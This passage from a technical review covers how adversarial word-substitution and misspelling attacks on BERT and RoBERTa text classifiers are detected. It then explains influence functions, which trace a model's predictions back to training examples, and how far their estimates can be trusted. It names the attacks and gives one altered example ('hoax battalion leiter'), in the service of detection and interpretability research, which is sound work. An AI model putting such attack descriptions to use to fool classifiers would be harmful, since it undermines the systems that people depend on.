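The separate results for each dataset suggest another reading. Each correlation pools 24 results from three datasets, two models and four ways of choosing words. Rankings were generally worse on IMDB, which Tuck and Verma attribute to the length of the reviews, yet detection of DeepWordBug was most accurate there. These differences lower the pooled correlation, even if better rankings help within each dataset. On RoBERTa, using gradient ranking instead of random words raised the detection of DeepWordBug from 78.1% to 92.7% on Yelp and from 78.1% to 89.5% on AG News. On IMDB, detection rose only from 93.6% to 95.8%, because random words already worked so well.

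IMDB is the clearest case in which a detector can catch an attack without identifying which misspelling led the model to the wrong answer. Misspellings make the representation of a long review so unstable that masking almost any 20 words reveals the attack.

### Attacks the detector has not seen

If instability were a general property of fooled texts, a detector trained on one attack should also recognise texts altered by other attacks. Tuck and Verma tested this on Yelp and IMDB reviews. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are adversarial) and recall (the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags).

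| F1 of GPS | Tested on DeepWordBug | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on DeepWordBug | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.649 |
| Trained on TextFooler | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| Trained on BERT-Attack | 0.862 | 0.875 | 0.844 |

Most transfers worked well. The exception was the detector trained on DeepWordBug, whose F1 fell from 0.943 to 0.649 on BERT-Attack. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67 on a test set with equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, so this detector was practically useless there.

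Tuck and Verma argue that the fall occurs because DeepWordBug is the weakest attack and detectors transfer poorly from weaker attacks to stronger ones. Another possible cause is how GPS calculates importance. It adds up the gradients of all the pieces of a word, and misspelled words often break into several pieces, so they may get unusually high scores. A detector could learn to rely on these scores and then miss BERT-Attack's replacements, which are ordinary words that suit their context. Either way, the detector learned something more specific to DeepWordBug than a general instability.

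Changing the dataset or the model hurt detection less. A detector trained on Yelp had an F1 of 0.878 on IMDB reviews, compared with 0.883 on Yelp. F1 fell from 0.886 to 0.827 when a detector trained on RoBERTa was applied to DeBERTa, and rose from 0.852 to 0.880 in the opposite direction. The signal therefore doesn't depend much on the subject of the texts or on the particular model.

### How steeply the loss rises

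Masking removes a whole word, which is a large and rather arbitrary change. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, keep all the words and instead move the vectors that represent them. If *x*₀ stands for the word vectors of a text and *y*\* for the label the model predicts, they look for the highest loss within a small distance *ε*:

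max ℓ(*x*, *y*\*) over all *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ *ε*

They approach this maximum by taking repeated steps along the gradient. The more the loss rises, the sharper the loss surface is around the text. Altered texts tend to lie in narrow valleys, where the loss is low but rises steeply on all sides, while ordinary texts lie in wide, flat ones.

Zheng and colleagues explain this by distance from the decision boundary. Attacks stop once an example is just across the boundary, whereas training generally moves ordinary examples away from it by lowering their loss.

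Sharpness partly measures how uncertain the model is, so a text close to the boundary looks sharper. In a two-class model, let *m* be the amount by which the predicted class outscores the other, so that the loss for the predicted label is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If a small change lowers *m* by 1, the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.05 for a text that starts at *m* = 4, and from 0.60 to 1.17 for a text that starts at *m* = 0.2. The same change in *m* raises the loss about 19 times as much for the second text because the model was less certain of its label.

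On BERT, the method detected TextFooler with 96.3% accuracy on AG News and 90.9% on IMDB. Against the stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues, accuracy fell to 70.4% and 84.7%. The stricter attack succeeds on far fewer texts, probably those that were already close to the decision boundary. If so, their unaltered versions would also be sharp, which would make them harder to distinguish from the altered ones.

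The selection of texts may matter even more than the method. On AG News, with BERT as the target and the same strict attack, Yoo and colleagues' density-based detector had an AUC of 67.0% in the tests by Zheng and colleagues but 95.4% in those by Zhu and colleagues. Comparing detectors across studies is therefore risky.

Tuck and Verma ran both methods on the same texts. Loss sharpness was slightly better than gradient-based GPS against BERT-Attack (85.1% average accuracy compared with 83.2%) and clearly worse against DeepWordBug (84.9% compared with 92.9%). On IMDB reviews altered by DeepWordBug, even GPS with random words did better than sharpness. Evidently, a misspelled review's representation can shift a lot when a word is masked even if the loss around the review isn't unusually steep, so the two kinds of instability overlap only partly.

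### Replacing words and watching the answer

Neither measure shows which words the wrong answer depends on. Detectors that remove or replace words and then check the target model's output come closer to showing this.

Zhang and colleagues' detector replaces each word with three alternatives from a language model, one at a time. On AG News texts attacked with TextFooler, at least 46% of the words never changed a BERT classifier's label when replaced, and about 70% changed it at most once in three tries. Skipping that 70% barely affected detection. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that random words are almost as sensitive as important ones, because that study measured shifts in the representation rather than changes in the label. A few words determine the label, and masking any other word may shift an adversarial text's representation without moving it back across the decision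 boundary.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that masked the important words without replacing them. Detection accuracy for BERT on AG News dropped from 97.9% to 94.7% for TextFooler and from 94.0% to 87.8% for DeepWordBug. Natural replacements therefore help, but masking alone accounts for most of the detection accuracy. This weakens their claim that the detector works by returning altered texts to the data manifold, since a text containing a mask symbol is not ordinary text.

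Zhu and colleagues' detector masks the five most suspicious words together. They argue that in an unaltered text, ranking by gradient selects the words that carry the meaning, such as the adjectives in a review. Masking several of those words also changes the model's confidence, which causes false alarms. GPS and the detector by Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by masking words one at a time.

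Some of Zhu and colleagues' examples come close to explaining an individual error. One news item about an email scam mentions a police "fraud squad chief". BERT classified it as science and technology with 97% probability. After an attack changed the phrase to "hoax battalion leiter", BERT classified the item as world news with 54% probability. When the detector masked most of this phrase and one other word, the classification returned to science and technology with 96% probability. The error therefore depended on the masked words, but it is unclear why BERT associates them with world news.

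In another example, an attack changed eleven words in a report on an Olympic cycling race, and BERT reclassified it from sports to science and technology. With five of the altered words masked, BERT again predicted "sports", with a probability of 98%, although the other six, including "routing bicycles", were still there. The error therefore depended on several changes acting together.

In the three examples that Zhu and colleagues print, BERT gave its wrong answers probabilities of 54%, 63% and 72%, compared with at least 97% for the correct answers on the original texts. These altered texts were much closer to a decision boundary than the originals, but three selected examples can't show whether that is typical.

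## How influence functions trace a prediction to training examples

The direct way to find which training examples led BERT to associate "hoax battalion leiter" with world news is to remove each example in turn, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. With 10,000 examples, this takes 10,000 training runs.

Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate how a training example affects a prediction. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how individual data points affect a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

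### From extra weight to a score

Koh and Liang start with a model whose parameters *θ̂* minimise the average loss over *n* training examples:

*R*(*θ*) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*)

Each *z*ᵢ is a training input with its label, and *L* is the loss on it. They assume that *R* is strictly convex, meaning it is bowl-shaped with one lowest point.

The first step is to give one training example *z* a small extra weight *ε*, so that training minimises *R*(*θ*) + *ε* *L*(*z*, *θ*) instead of *R*(*θ*). Every example starts with a weight of 1/*n*, so setting *ε* to −1/*n* removes *z*.

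The second step is to work out how far the lowest point moves. Call this movement Δ. The gradient of *R* is zero at *θ̂*, and after the move it is approximately *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *R*, which records how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. The extra weight adds approximately *ε* *g*(*z*), where *g*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. The total gradient has to be zero at the new lowest point, so *H*Δ + *ε* *g*(*z*) ≈ 0, which gives

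Δ ≈ −*ε* *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

This is easy to check with a one-parameter model. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a number *z* is ½(*θ* − *z*)². The best parameter is the mean, 4. The second derivative is 1 and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so Δ ≈ 6*ε*. Removing the 10 means setting *ε* to −1/4, which gives an estimated new mean of 2.5, while the true mean of the other three numbers is 2. The error shrinks as the training set grows, and with 10,000 numbers the estimated change would be within 0.01% of the true change.

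The third step applies the chain rule. If the parameters move by Δ, the loss on a test example *t* changes by about *g*(*t*)ᵀΔ. Dividing by *ε* gives the influence score:

*I*(*z*, *t*) = −*g*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

A negative score means that extra weight on *z* would lower the loss on *t*, so *z* is helpful. A positive score means that *z* is harmful. Dividing the score by *n* and reversing its sign estimates how much the loss on *t* would change if *z* were removed.

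Other studies use the opposite sign, which makes it easy to confuse helpful examples with harmful ones. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) gives Koh and Liang's formula, but its algorithm selects the examples with the highest scores as helpful. Using the algorithm with that formula as written would swap the two groups. All scores below use Koh and Liang's sign.

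Koh and Liang used influence scores to trace an error they had deliberately caused. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children, three of them readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these misclassified children, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The child who had not been readmitted was helpful, and the other three were harmful. The model's coefficients did not identify the cause as clearly, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature marking a patient as a child.

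### What the Hessian does and how to avoid inverting it

If *z* were the only example that mattered, extra weight on it would move the parameters along −*g*(*z*), the direction in which its loss falls fastest. The inverse Hessian adjusts this direction to account for the other training examples. The parameters hardly change in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because a small move there would raise the loss on many of these examples, but they can move further in directions where it is nearly flat.

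For a large model, we can't compute the inverse Hessian directly. The Hessian of a model with *p* parameters has *p*² entries, or 10¹⁶ for 100 million parameters. Building and inverting it takes on the order of *np*² + *p*³ operations.

Koh and Liang avoid this by computing only the product *s* = *H*⁻¹*g*(*t*), once for each test input. The score of any training example is then −*s*ᵀ*g*(*z*). This is possible because multiplying the Hessian of one example's loss by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient and doesn't require writing out the matrix.

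One way to find *s* is the method of conjugate gradients, which treats the inversion as a minimisation problem and improves the answer step by step. Each step passes through the whole training set. A faster method, by Agarwal and colleagues, uses a randomly chosen training example at each step. It starts with *s*₀ = *g*(*t*) and repeats

*s*ⱼ = *g*(*t*) + (1 − *H*ⱼ) *s*ⱼ₋₁

where *H*ⱼ is the Hessian for the chosen example and 1 stands for the identity matrix. With a single parameter, a constant Hessian of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 1/0.5 = 2. The loss must first be scaled so that the Hessian is not too large, or the values may grow without limit. On a set of 55,000 handwritten digits, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten runs of 5,000 steps each, fewer steps in total than there were images.

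Neural networks break the assumption behind the derivation because their loss is not convex and training often stops before it reaches a minimum. The Hessian can therefore have negative curvature in some directions. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant *λ* to the curvature in every direction, as if training had also penalised large parameters. Damping does not guarantee accurate scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, still recommends influence functions for finding training examples that may explain a misclassification, but notes that the estimate can fail if retraining would move the parameters far.

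Newer methods mostly try to reduce computation. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, mention EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is easier to invert, and random projections, which reduce the gradients' dimension. TracIn avoids the Hessian by summing dot products of training and test gradients from several stages of training. If it uses only the final stage, its scores match, up to scale, those from Koh and Liang's formula with *H* set to the identity matrix.

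### Residuals and similarity

In a two-class model with a logistic output, the score splits into parts that are easy to interpret. Let *φ* be the representation at the penultimate layer and *w* the weights of the last layer. The predicted probability of label 1 is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*·*φ*)), and the gradient of the loss with respect to *w* is (*p* − *y*)*φ*, where *y* is the true label, 0 or 1. The factor *p* − *y* is the residual. If only the last layer's weights can change, substituting this gradient into the formula gives

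*I*(*z*, *t*) = −(*p*ₜ − *y*ₜ) × (*p*_z − *y*_z) × *φ*ₜᵀ *H*⁻¹ *φ*_z

The score is therefore minus the product of the test residual, the training residual and a similarity between the two representations. The nearest-neighbour methods use only a form of this similarity. The test residual is the same for every training example, so it can at most reverse their order, but the training residual varies between examples and can change the order completely. For example, a training review that matches the altered review almost exactly will have little influence if BERT already gives its label a probability of 99.9%.

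The formula also applies to a model whose lower layers can change. Tailor and colleagues show that the gradient is still the residual times a vector, but the vector now contains the derivatives of the model's output with respect to each parameter. Two texts are then similar if the same parameter changes would affect the model's output for both, even if their representations at the penultimate layer are not close.

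In a simple example, *H* is the identity matrix, the weights are (2, −2), and the test point is (1, 0) with label 1. The model gives this label a probability of 0.881, so the test residual is −0.119. Two training examples, A and B, also have label 1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | (1, −0.1) | (0.4, 0.9) |
| Distance from the test point | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Predicted probability of label 1 | 0.900 | 0.269 |
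| Residual | −0.100 | −0.731 |
| Similarity to the test point | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Influence score | −0.012 | −0.035 |

Training example A is almost identical to the test point, and training example B is more than ten times as far away. Yet B counts as about three times as helpful, because the model fits it badly and giving it extra weight would change the parameters more.

The Hessian can turn a helpful example into a harmful one. Suppose its diagonal entries are still 1 but the other two are 0.5, as can happen when the two features tend to rise together in the training data. A's similarity to the test point becomes 1.4, and B's becomes −0.07. B's score changes from −0.035 to +0.006, although its label still agrees with the test label. Upweighting B mainly raises the model's second weight, and the first weight falls slightly to preserve the fit to the other training examples. The prediction for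 the test point depends only on the first weight, so its loss rises.

Koh and Liang found the same effect in a logistic regression that distinguished the digits 1 and 7. Because all pixel values are zero or positive, leaving out the Hessian made every training image of a 7 seem helpful for recognising a 7, but including it showed that many were harmful. In this form of the score, *H* acts like the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance, because both adjust for how the training data vary in each direction.

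The scores can also show that two models reach the same answer differently. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish and chose a fish that both classified correctly. One was a support vector machine that compared pixels. Its training images had less influence the further their pixels were from the fish's, and nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs mostly harmful. The other was a logistic regression on the last layer of representations from Inception, a large image network. For this model, influence was much less related to pixel distance, and one of the most helpful images was a dog. By the formula, a dog can help the model recognise a fish if their similarity is negative, because learning to classify that dog correctly then also pushes the fish towards its correct class.

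### When badly fitted examples dominate

Example B illustrates a common complaint about influence scores. A mislabelled or unusual training example has a large residual, so it can rank near the top for many different test inputs, and its high rank then does little to explain any particular prediction. The same tendency is useful for cleaning data. Koh and Liang reversed a tenth of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails used to train a spam filter, then checked the emails in order of each email's influence on its own loss. This found the wrong labels sooner than checking at random or starting with the highest-loss emails.

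Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, therefore ask which training example would change the test loss most if the parameters could move only by a fixed amount. They call the answer relative influence. It is the ordinary score divided by the length of the parameter change that the example causes:

*I*(*z*, *t*) / ‖*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*)‖

When *H* is the identity, this means dividing by the length of the training gradient, which is 0.100 for A and 0.720 for B. Their scores become −0.119 and −0.048, so the nearby, well-fitted A now ranks first.

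Relative influence changes the order of the training examples because the size of the training residual appears in both the score and the divisor, so it cancels. Tailor and colleagues derive this for Barshan and colleagues' second version, which limits the change in the model's loss instead of its parameters, and conclude that the result does not depend on the labels. However, the sign of the residual does not cancel, so the labels still determine whether an example is helpful or harmful. The strength of the influence depends on the angle between the two representations, adjusted by the Hessian, which makes relative influence much more like a nearest-neighbour search.

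Barshan and colleagues identified the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 handwritten digits. With ordinary influence, only 2,704 different training images appeared, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 17%. With relative influence, 8,582 appeared, and the average probability was 93%. To check that these examples still mattered, they removed the top-ranked image for each of 100 test digits and retrained the model each time.

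| How the removed image was chosen | Rise in test loss | Change in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| Relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

Relative influence had almost as much effect on the test digit as ordinary influence, a difference within the margin of error, but moved the parameters only a tenth as far. Removing the nearest neighbour had about half the effect on the test digit, which suggests that similarity alone misses some of what matters, although these margins of error are also wide. The top-ranked examples by relative influence included 26–35% of the nearest neighbours in this model, compared with 1.3–2.7% for ordinary influence.

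Another test used a text classifier, a network that read surnames letter by letter and predicted their language. For "Vasyukov", which it correctly classified as Russian, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Nasikan". This list mostly shows which Russian names are hard for the model to classify. Relative influence returned "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other Russian names ending in "kov", which suggests that the model recognises the ending.

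When a text fools the classifier, the choice between ordinary and relative influence depends on the suspected cause. If BERT learned from one mislabelled review to treat "adequate" as a complaint, ordinary influence is more likely to find that review, and relative influence may rank it lower because BERT fits it badly. If many ordinary reviews contributed to the error, relative influence should show the cause more clearly. In one of Barshan and colleagues' examples, an image network classified a red truck as a car, and relative influence returned red cars of similar shape, which plausibly explain the mistake.

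### Which label to use for a fooled text

The influence score depends on the loss, which is computed against a label. For a text that fools the classifier, this can be either the correct label or the one the model predicted. Helpful training examples are those that would push the model towards the right answer if the correct label is used, or those that support the wrong answer if the predicted label is used.

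In a two-class task, changing the test label changes the test residual from *p* − 1 to *p*, or the reverse. Since *p* − 1 is always negative and *p* is always positive, every score changes sign. If the test label in the worked example is 0 instead of 1, the scores of A and B become +0.088 and +0.258, so both examples change from helpful to harmful. Their scores are also 7.4 times as large, because the model gave label 0 a probability of only 0.119. Changing the label also reverses the ranking, so if a study doesn't state which label it used, readers can't tell whether its "helpful" examples support the error or oppose it.

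With three classes, as in MultiNLI, the lists can differ in other ways. Each residual becomes a vector with one entry per class, and the product of the two residuals becomes a dot product. Suppose BERT gives a fooled pair probabilities of 0.6 for contradiction, 0.3 for entailment and 0.1 for neutral, and the correct label is entailment. The residuals are (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) with the predicted label and (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) with the correct one. Take a training pair labelled neutral whose residuals are (0.1, 0.1, −0.2), and let the similarity be 1 and the Hessian the identity. Its score is +0.03 with either label, because giving this pair more weight would raise the fooled pair's probability of neutral and lower its probabilities of the other two classes.

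Koh and Liang define the score with the test example's own label, which suits a developer who knows that the prediction is wrong and wants to correct it. Cohen and colleagues look for the training examples that support the network's prediction, whether or not the image is adversarial. Their detector, like GPS, doesn't have the correct label. Using the predicted label also avoids a problem with texts such as "digit of speech", whose original label may no longer be right.

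### A test on BERT

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) present what they describe as the first extensive evaluation of influence functions on language tasks. They asked whether the scores work for a model like BERT and whether they agree with methods that rank the words of the input. They used unaltered test texts, and Tonni and Dras later applied influence functions to adversarial ones.

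Han and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on two datasets. It reached 89.6% accuracy after training on 10,000 short film-review sentences, and 84.6% after training on 10,000 pairs from MultiNLI, with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into one class. They trained only the last four of BERT's twelve layers and the output layer, which reduced the number of parameters to consider. They explained predictions for 50 review sentences and for 30 inference pairs from HANS, a diagnostic set in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, always using the predicted label. Even with this small training set, scoring all 10,000 examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a single graphics card, so 1,000 test inputs would take about a week.

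To check the scores, they removed a tenth of the training examples at a time, retrained BERT and measured how its confidence in the original prediction changed. They repeated this with five random seeds.

| Change in confidence (%) after removing | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most helpful tenth | −6.0 | −11.6 |
| Most harmful tenth | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Tenth with scores nearest zero | −1.3 | +1.0 |
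| Random tenth | −1.7 | +0.1 |

Removing the most helpful examples clearly reduced confidence in both tasks, but the evidence for harmful examples is weaker. On the inference task, removing them raised confidence by 2.0, with a reported uncertainty of 1.4. The change after random removal has an uncertainty of 1.1, so the two changes could be the same. This matters for texts that fool the classifier, because when influence is computed for the correct label, the harmful examples are the ones that contributed to the error.

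The test also doesn't show how accurate the individual scores are, because each removal involved 1,000 examples. Helpful examples probably tend to have the predicted label, so removing 1,000 of them would make that label rarer in the training set, and that alone may explain some of the fall in confidence. Removing random examples with the same label would have been a stricter comparison.

### Agreement with word importance

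Han and colleagues compared the influence scores with saliency, a measure of how much each word supports the predicted label. They calculated saliency by multiplying the gradient at each word's vector by the vector itself. The result is positive if the word supports the prediction and negative if it counts against it.

On the sentiment task, influence functions and saliency agreed. Among training sentences with the predicted label, those containing the test sentence's most supportive word were generally more helpful than those containing a word of moderate saliency. The trend was the opposite on the inference task.

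A second experiment deleted one word from the test text and recalculated the influence scores. The table shows what share of the ten highest-scoring training examples (the top 0.1%) stayed in the top ten.

| Overlap (%) after deleting | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Word that most supports the prediction | 65.2 | 46.0 |
| Word of median saliency | 84.2 | 79.3 |
| Word that most opposes the prediction | 75.6 | 33.0 |

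On sentiment, deleting the most supportive word changed the list most, as expected if both methods describe the same reasoning. On inference, deleting the most opposing word had the largest effect. Han and colleagues conclude that the two methods can explain an inference prediction very differently. They argue that highlighting single words suits sentiment, where a word such as "awful" can decide the answer, but not inference, which depends on how the words of two sentences relate.

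The disagreement is narrower than this suggests. On inference, deleting the word with the highest or lowest saliency score changed the list far more than deleting a word with a median score, so saliency did identify the words that mattered but got the direction of their effect wrong. Some of the low overlap may also come from changes in the prediction. If deleting a word flipped the predicted label and Han and colleagues then used the new label, the list of helpful examples would have been reversed.

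Deleting one important word from an ordinary sentence can replace a third of its most influential training examples in sentiment classification and two-thirds in natural language inference. If an attack changes the list by a similar amount, that change alone does little to explain why the attack succeeded.

### Finding misleading regularities in the training data

Influential examples can reveal a shortcut that no single word would show. One HANS pair has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly predicted "entailment", but the training pairs that most supported this prediction were unrelated to active and passive sentences. In one of them, the premise and the hypothesis were both "Because you're having fun." The premise and hypothesis in the influential pairs shared many words, so BERT may have relied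 on this overlap rather than on who encouraged whom.

To quantify this observation, Han and colleagues calculated the share of words common to the premise and hypothesis of each training pair, plotted it against the pair's influence on a given test prediction, and fitted a quadratic curve. A positive quadratic coefficient means the curve is U-shaped, so overlap is high among both the most helpful and the most harmful pairs. Both ends matter because of the residual form of the score. If BERT's representation strongly reflects word overlap, pairs with high overlap will be similar to one another, and their labels will determine whether they help or harm the prediction.

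The average coefficient was 0.00328 for HANS pairs that BERT labelled as entailment and 0.00330 for those it labelled as non-entailment. BERT therefore seems to have responded to the overlap even when it answered non-entailment. For 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs, the average was 0.00065, about a fifth as large.

Han and colleagues also negated the hypotheses of HANS pairs labelled as entailment, changing "The lawyers saw the professor" to "The lawyers did not see the professor". The coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the coefficient for negation in the training pairs rose from −0.00113 to +0.00027. BERT's prediction came to depend on different training examples after this small edit. The edit changed the correct label, but one could apply the same measure before and after an adversarial edit that leaves the label unchanged.

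The measure can test only regularities that someone has already thought of. Han and colleagues also stress that finding a regularity among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model used it. Pairs that share many words may have other things in common, such as short sentences or similar grammar. A more direct test would be to weaken the link between overlap and entailment in the training data, retrain BERT and check whether its answers to the same pairs change.

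## How far influence estimates can be trusted

An influence score estimates how retraining with a different weight on one training example would change the result. The derivation holds only if training has reached a minimum of the loss, the Hessian there is invertible, and the change in weight is very small. Fine-tuning a transformer such as BERT violates each of these conditions to some degree.

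People usually fine-tune BERT for only a few passes through the data, so further training would still move the parameters even if every example kept its weight.

The Hessian is unlikely to be invertible because the model has far more parameters than training examples. Han and colleagues trained four of BERT's layers, about 28 million parameters, on 10,000 examples. With two classes, the model's outputs on those examples can be written as 10,000 numbers, so small parameter changes can affect them in at most 10,000 independent directions. The training loss is flat or nearly flat in the millions of other directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the Hessian of such networks as singular or indefinite, which leaves the original formula undefined.

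Removing one review out of 10,000 changes the weighting of the training data only slightly, but the parameters can still move far in a direction where the loss is almost flat. Removing 1,000 examples at once, as Han and colleagues did, is a large change.

### Two ways to check a score

The most direct way to check an influence estimate is to remove one training example, retrain the model and compare the actual change in test loss with the predicted change. Researchers repeat this for several examples and report the correlation between the two. A single example has little effect on a large model, so random variation in training can hide that effect. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the top-ranked examples together.

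The other check removes random subsets and gives the linear datamodeling score, which Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, define for a single test input *t*. One draws a random subset *S* of the training examples, for instance 1% of them, and predicts the change in the test loss by adding up the individual effects:

predicted change = −(1/*n*) Σ *I*(*z*, *t*), summed over all *z* in *S*

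One then retrains the model without *S* and records the actual change. After repeating this for many subsets, one computes the score as the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, usually averaged over several test inputs. The score depends only on the order of the changes, not their size, so a method that predicts increases of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three subsets scores a perfect 1 even if retraining gives 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03.

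Both checks can miss examples that duplicate each other's effect. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) shows a decision boundary that barely moves when either of two similar points is removed but shifts completely when both are. Suppose two mislabelled reviews are each enough to teach BERT that "adequate" is a complaint. BERT still learns this if only one is removed, and a random 1% subset includes both only about once in 10,000 draws.

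### Correlations in deep image networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, applied the single-removal check to image networks of increasing size. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. They removed each test image's 40 most influential training images one at a time, and after each removal they continued training from the finished parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped.

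| Network | MNIST digits, highest loss | MNIST digits, median loss | CIFAR-10 photographs, highest loss | CIFAR-10 photographs, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The small network's correlation on the highest-loss digit fell from 0.87 to 0.35 without weight decay. But weight decay did not always help, since ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached a correlation of 0.69 without it. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

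Each figure in the table depends on one test image and 40 training images. Two unrelated rankings of 40 items often have a correlation of up to 0.3 in either direction, so the low values for ResNet-50 on digits are compatible with no relation. The estimates were mostly better for the image with the highest loss. This is mildly encouraging for studying fooled texts, which have a high loss when it is computed with the correct label, but a much lower one when it is computed with the label the model predicted.

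Basu and colleagues also found a problem with the check. When they trained the ImageNet model for two more passes with every image included, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million would probably have a much smaller effect, so the changes they measured after each removal may have come mostly from the extra training.

Basu and colleagues reported that on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened a small network from 8 units to 50, and that it also fell with depth. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They suspect that the apparent trend was chance variation, because Basu and colleagues reported no statistical tests.

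Their results for larger networks were no better than the original ones. Only a small, fully connected network trained on digits had a significant correlation. Even for that network, the test loss jumped sharply during retraining, which suggests that the network had left its minimum. They conclude that the retraining procedure may cause some of the apparent fragility. This weakens the evidence against influence functions, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate for a network of BERT's size.

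### What the estimates do approximate

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng et al., 2022) traces the difference between an influence estimate and retraining to five sources. The estimate describes a small move away from the trained parameters, whereas retraining from the start may end at a different minimum. Damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values. When training stops early, a retrained model also changes because it trains for longer. The last two sources are numerical errors from treating the change as linear and from approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

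In their experiments, the numerical errors were much smaller than the other three sources. They argue that influence functions therefore give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they define through the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If *θ*ˢ stands for the parameters at which training stopped, the PBRF for removing an example *z* gives the parameters *θ* that minimise

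(1/*n*) Σ *D*ᵢ(*θ*, *θ*ˢ) − (1/*n*) *L*(*z*, *θ*) + (*λ*/2) ‖*θ* − *θ*ˢ‖²

The middle term rewards a higher loss on *z*, so it pushes the model to forget that example. The last term penalises moving far from the old parameters. *D*ᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the model's prediction for training example *i* has moved from its earlier value.

With the usual classification loss, *D*ᵢ uses the model's earlier probabilities in place of the labels. Suppose BERT gave the correct label of a training review a probability of 0.7 when training stopped. Raising this to 0.9 would lower the ordinary loss from 0.36 to 0.11, so ordinary retraining would tend to do it. In the PBRF, the same change raises the penalty from 0 to 0.15, because the PBRF is meant to remove the effect of *z* and keep the model's other predictions the same.

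Bae and colleagues deleted random training examples one at a time from a set of handwritten digits and compared the influence estimates with three kinds of actual result.

| Rank correlation with influence estimates | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
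| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They deleted only 20 examples per network, so the moderate correlations are imprecise, but the contrast between the first and last columns is clear. They also trained a small two-layer transformer to predict text. The largest source of disagreement between its influence estimates and retraining was that training had stopped early, which is also normal when fine-tuning BERT.

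Later work has largely adopted this view. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) treats the PBRF as the quantity to approximate. It replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative, and adds damping. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also presents the PBRF as a response to the original method's poor performance in practice.

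The PBRF is useful for finding mislabelled examples, as Bae and colleagues argue, but it changes what a score can explain about an adversarial error. A high score for a review means that BERT's output for the altered text would change if the model were made to unlearn that review while keeping its other predictions. It doesn't mean that a BERT trained without the review would have classified the text correctly. The correlations near zero in the first column suggest that these two effects can be almost unrelated.

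### Text classifiers and random seeds

For text classifiers, the most direct evidence is still Han and colleagues' removal test on BERT. It supports the influence scores for large groups of helpful training examples, but not for any single highly ranked review.

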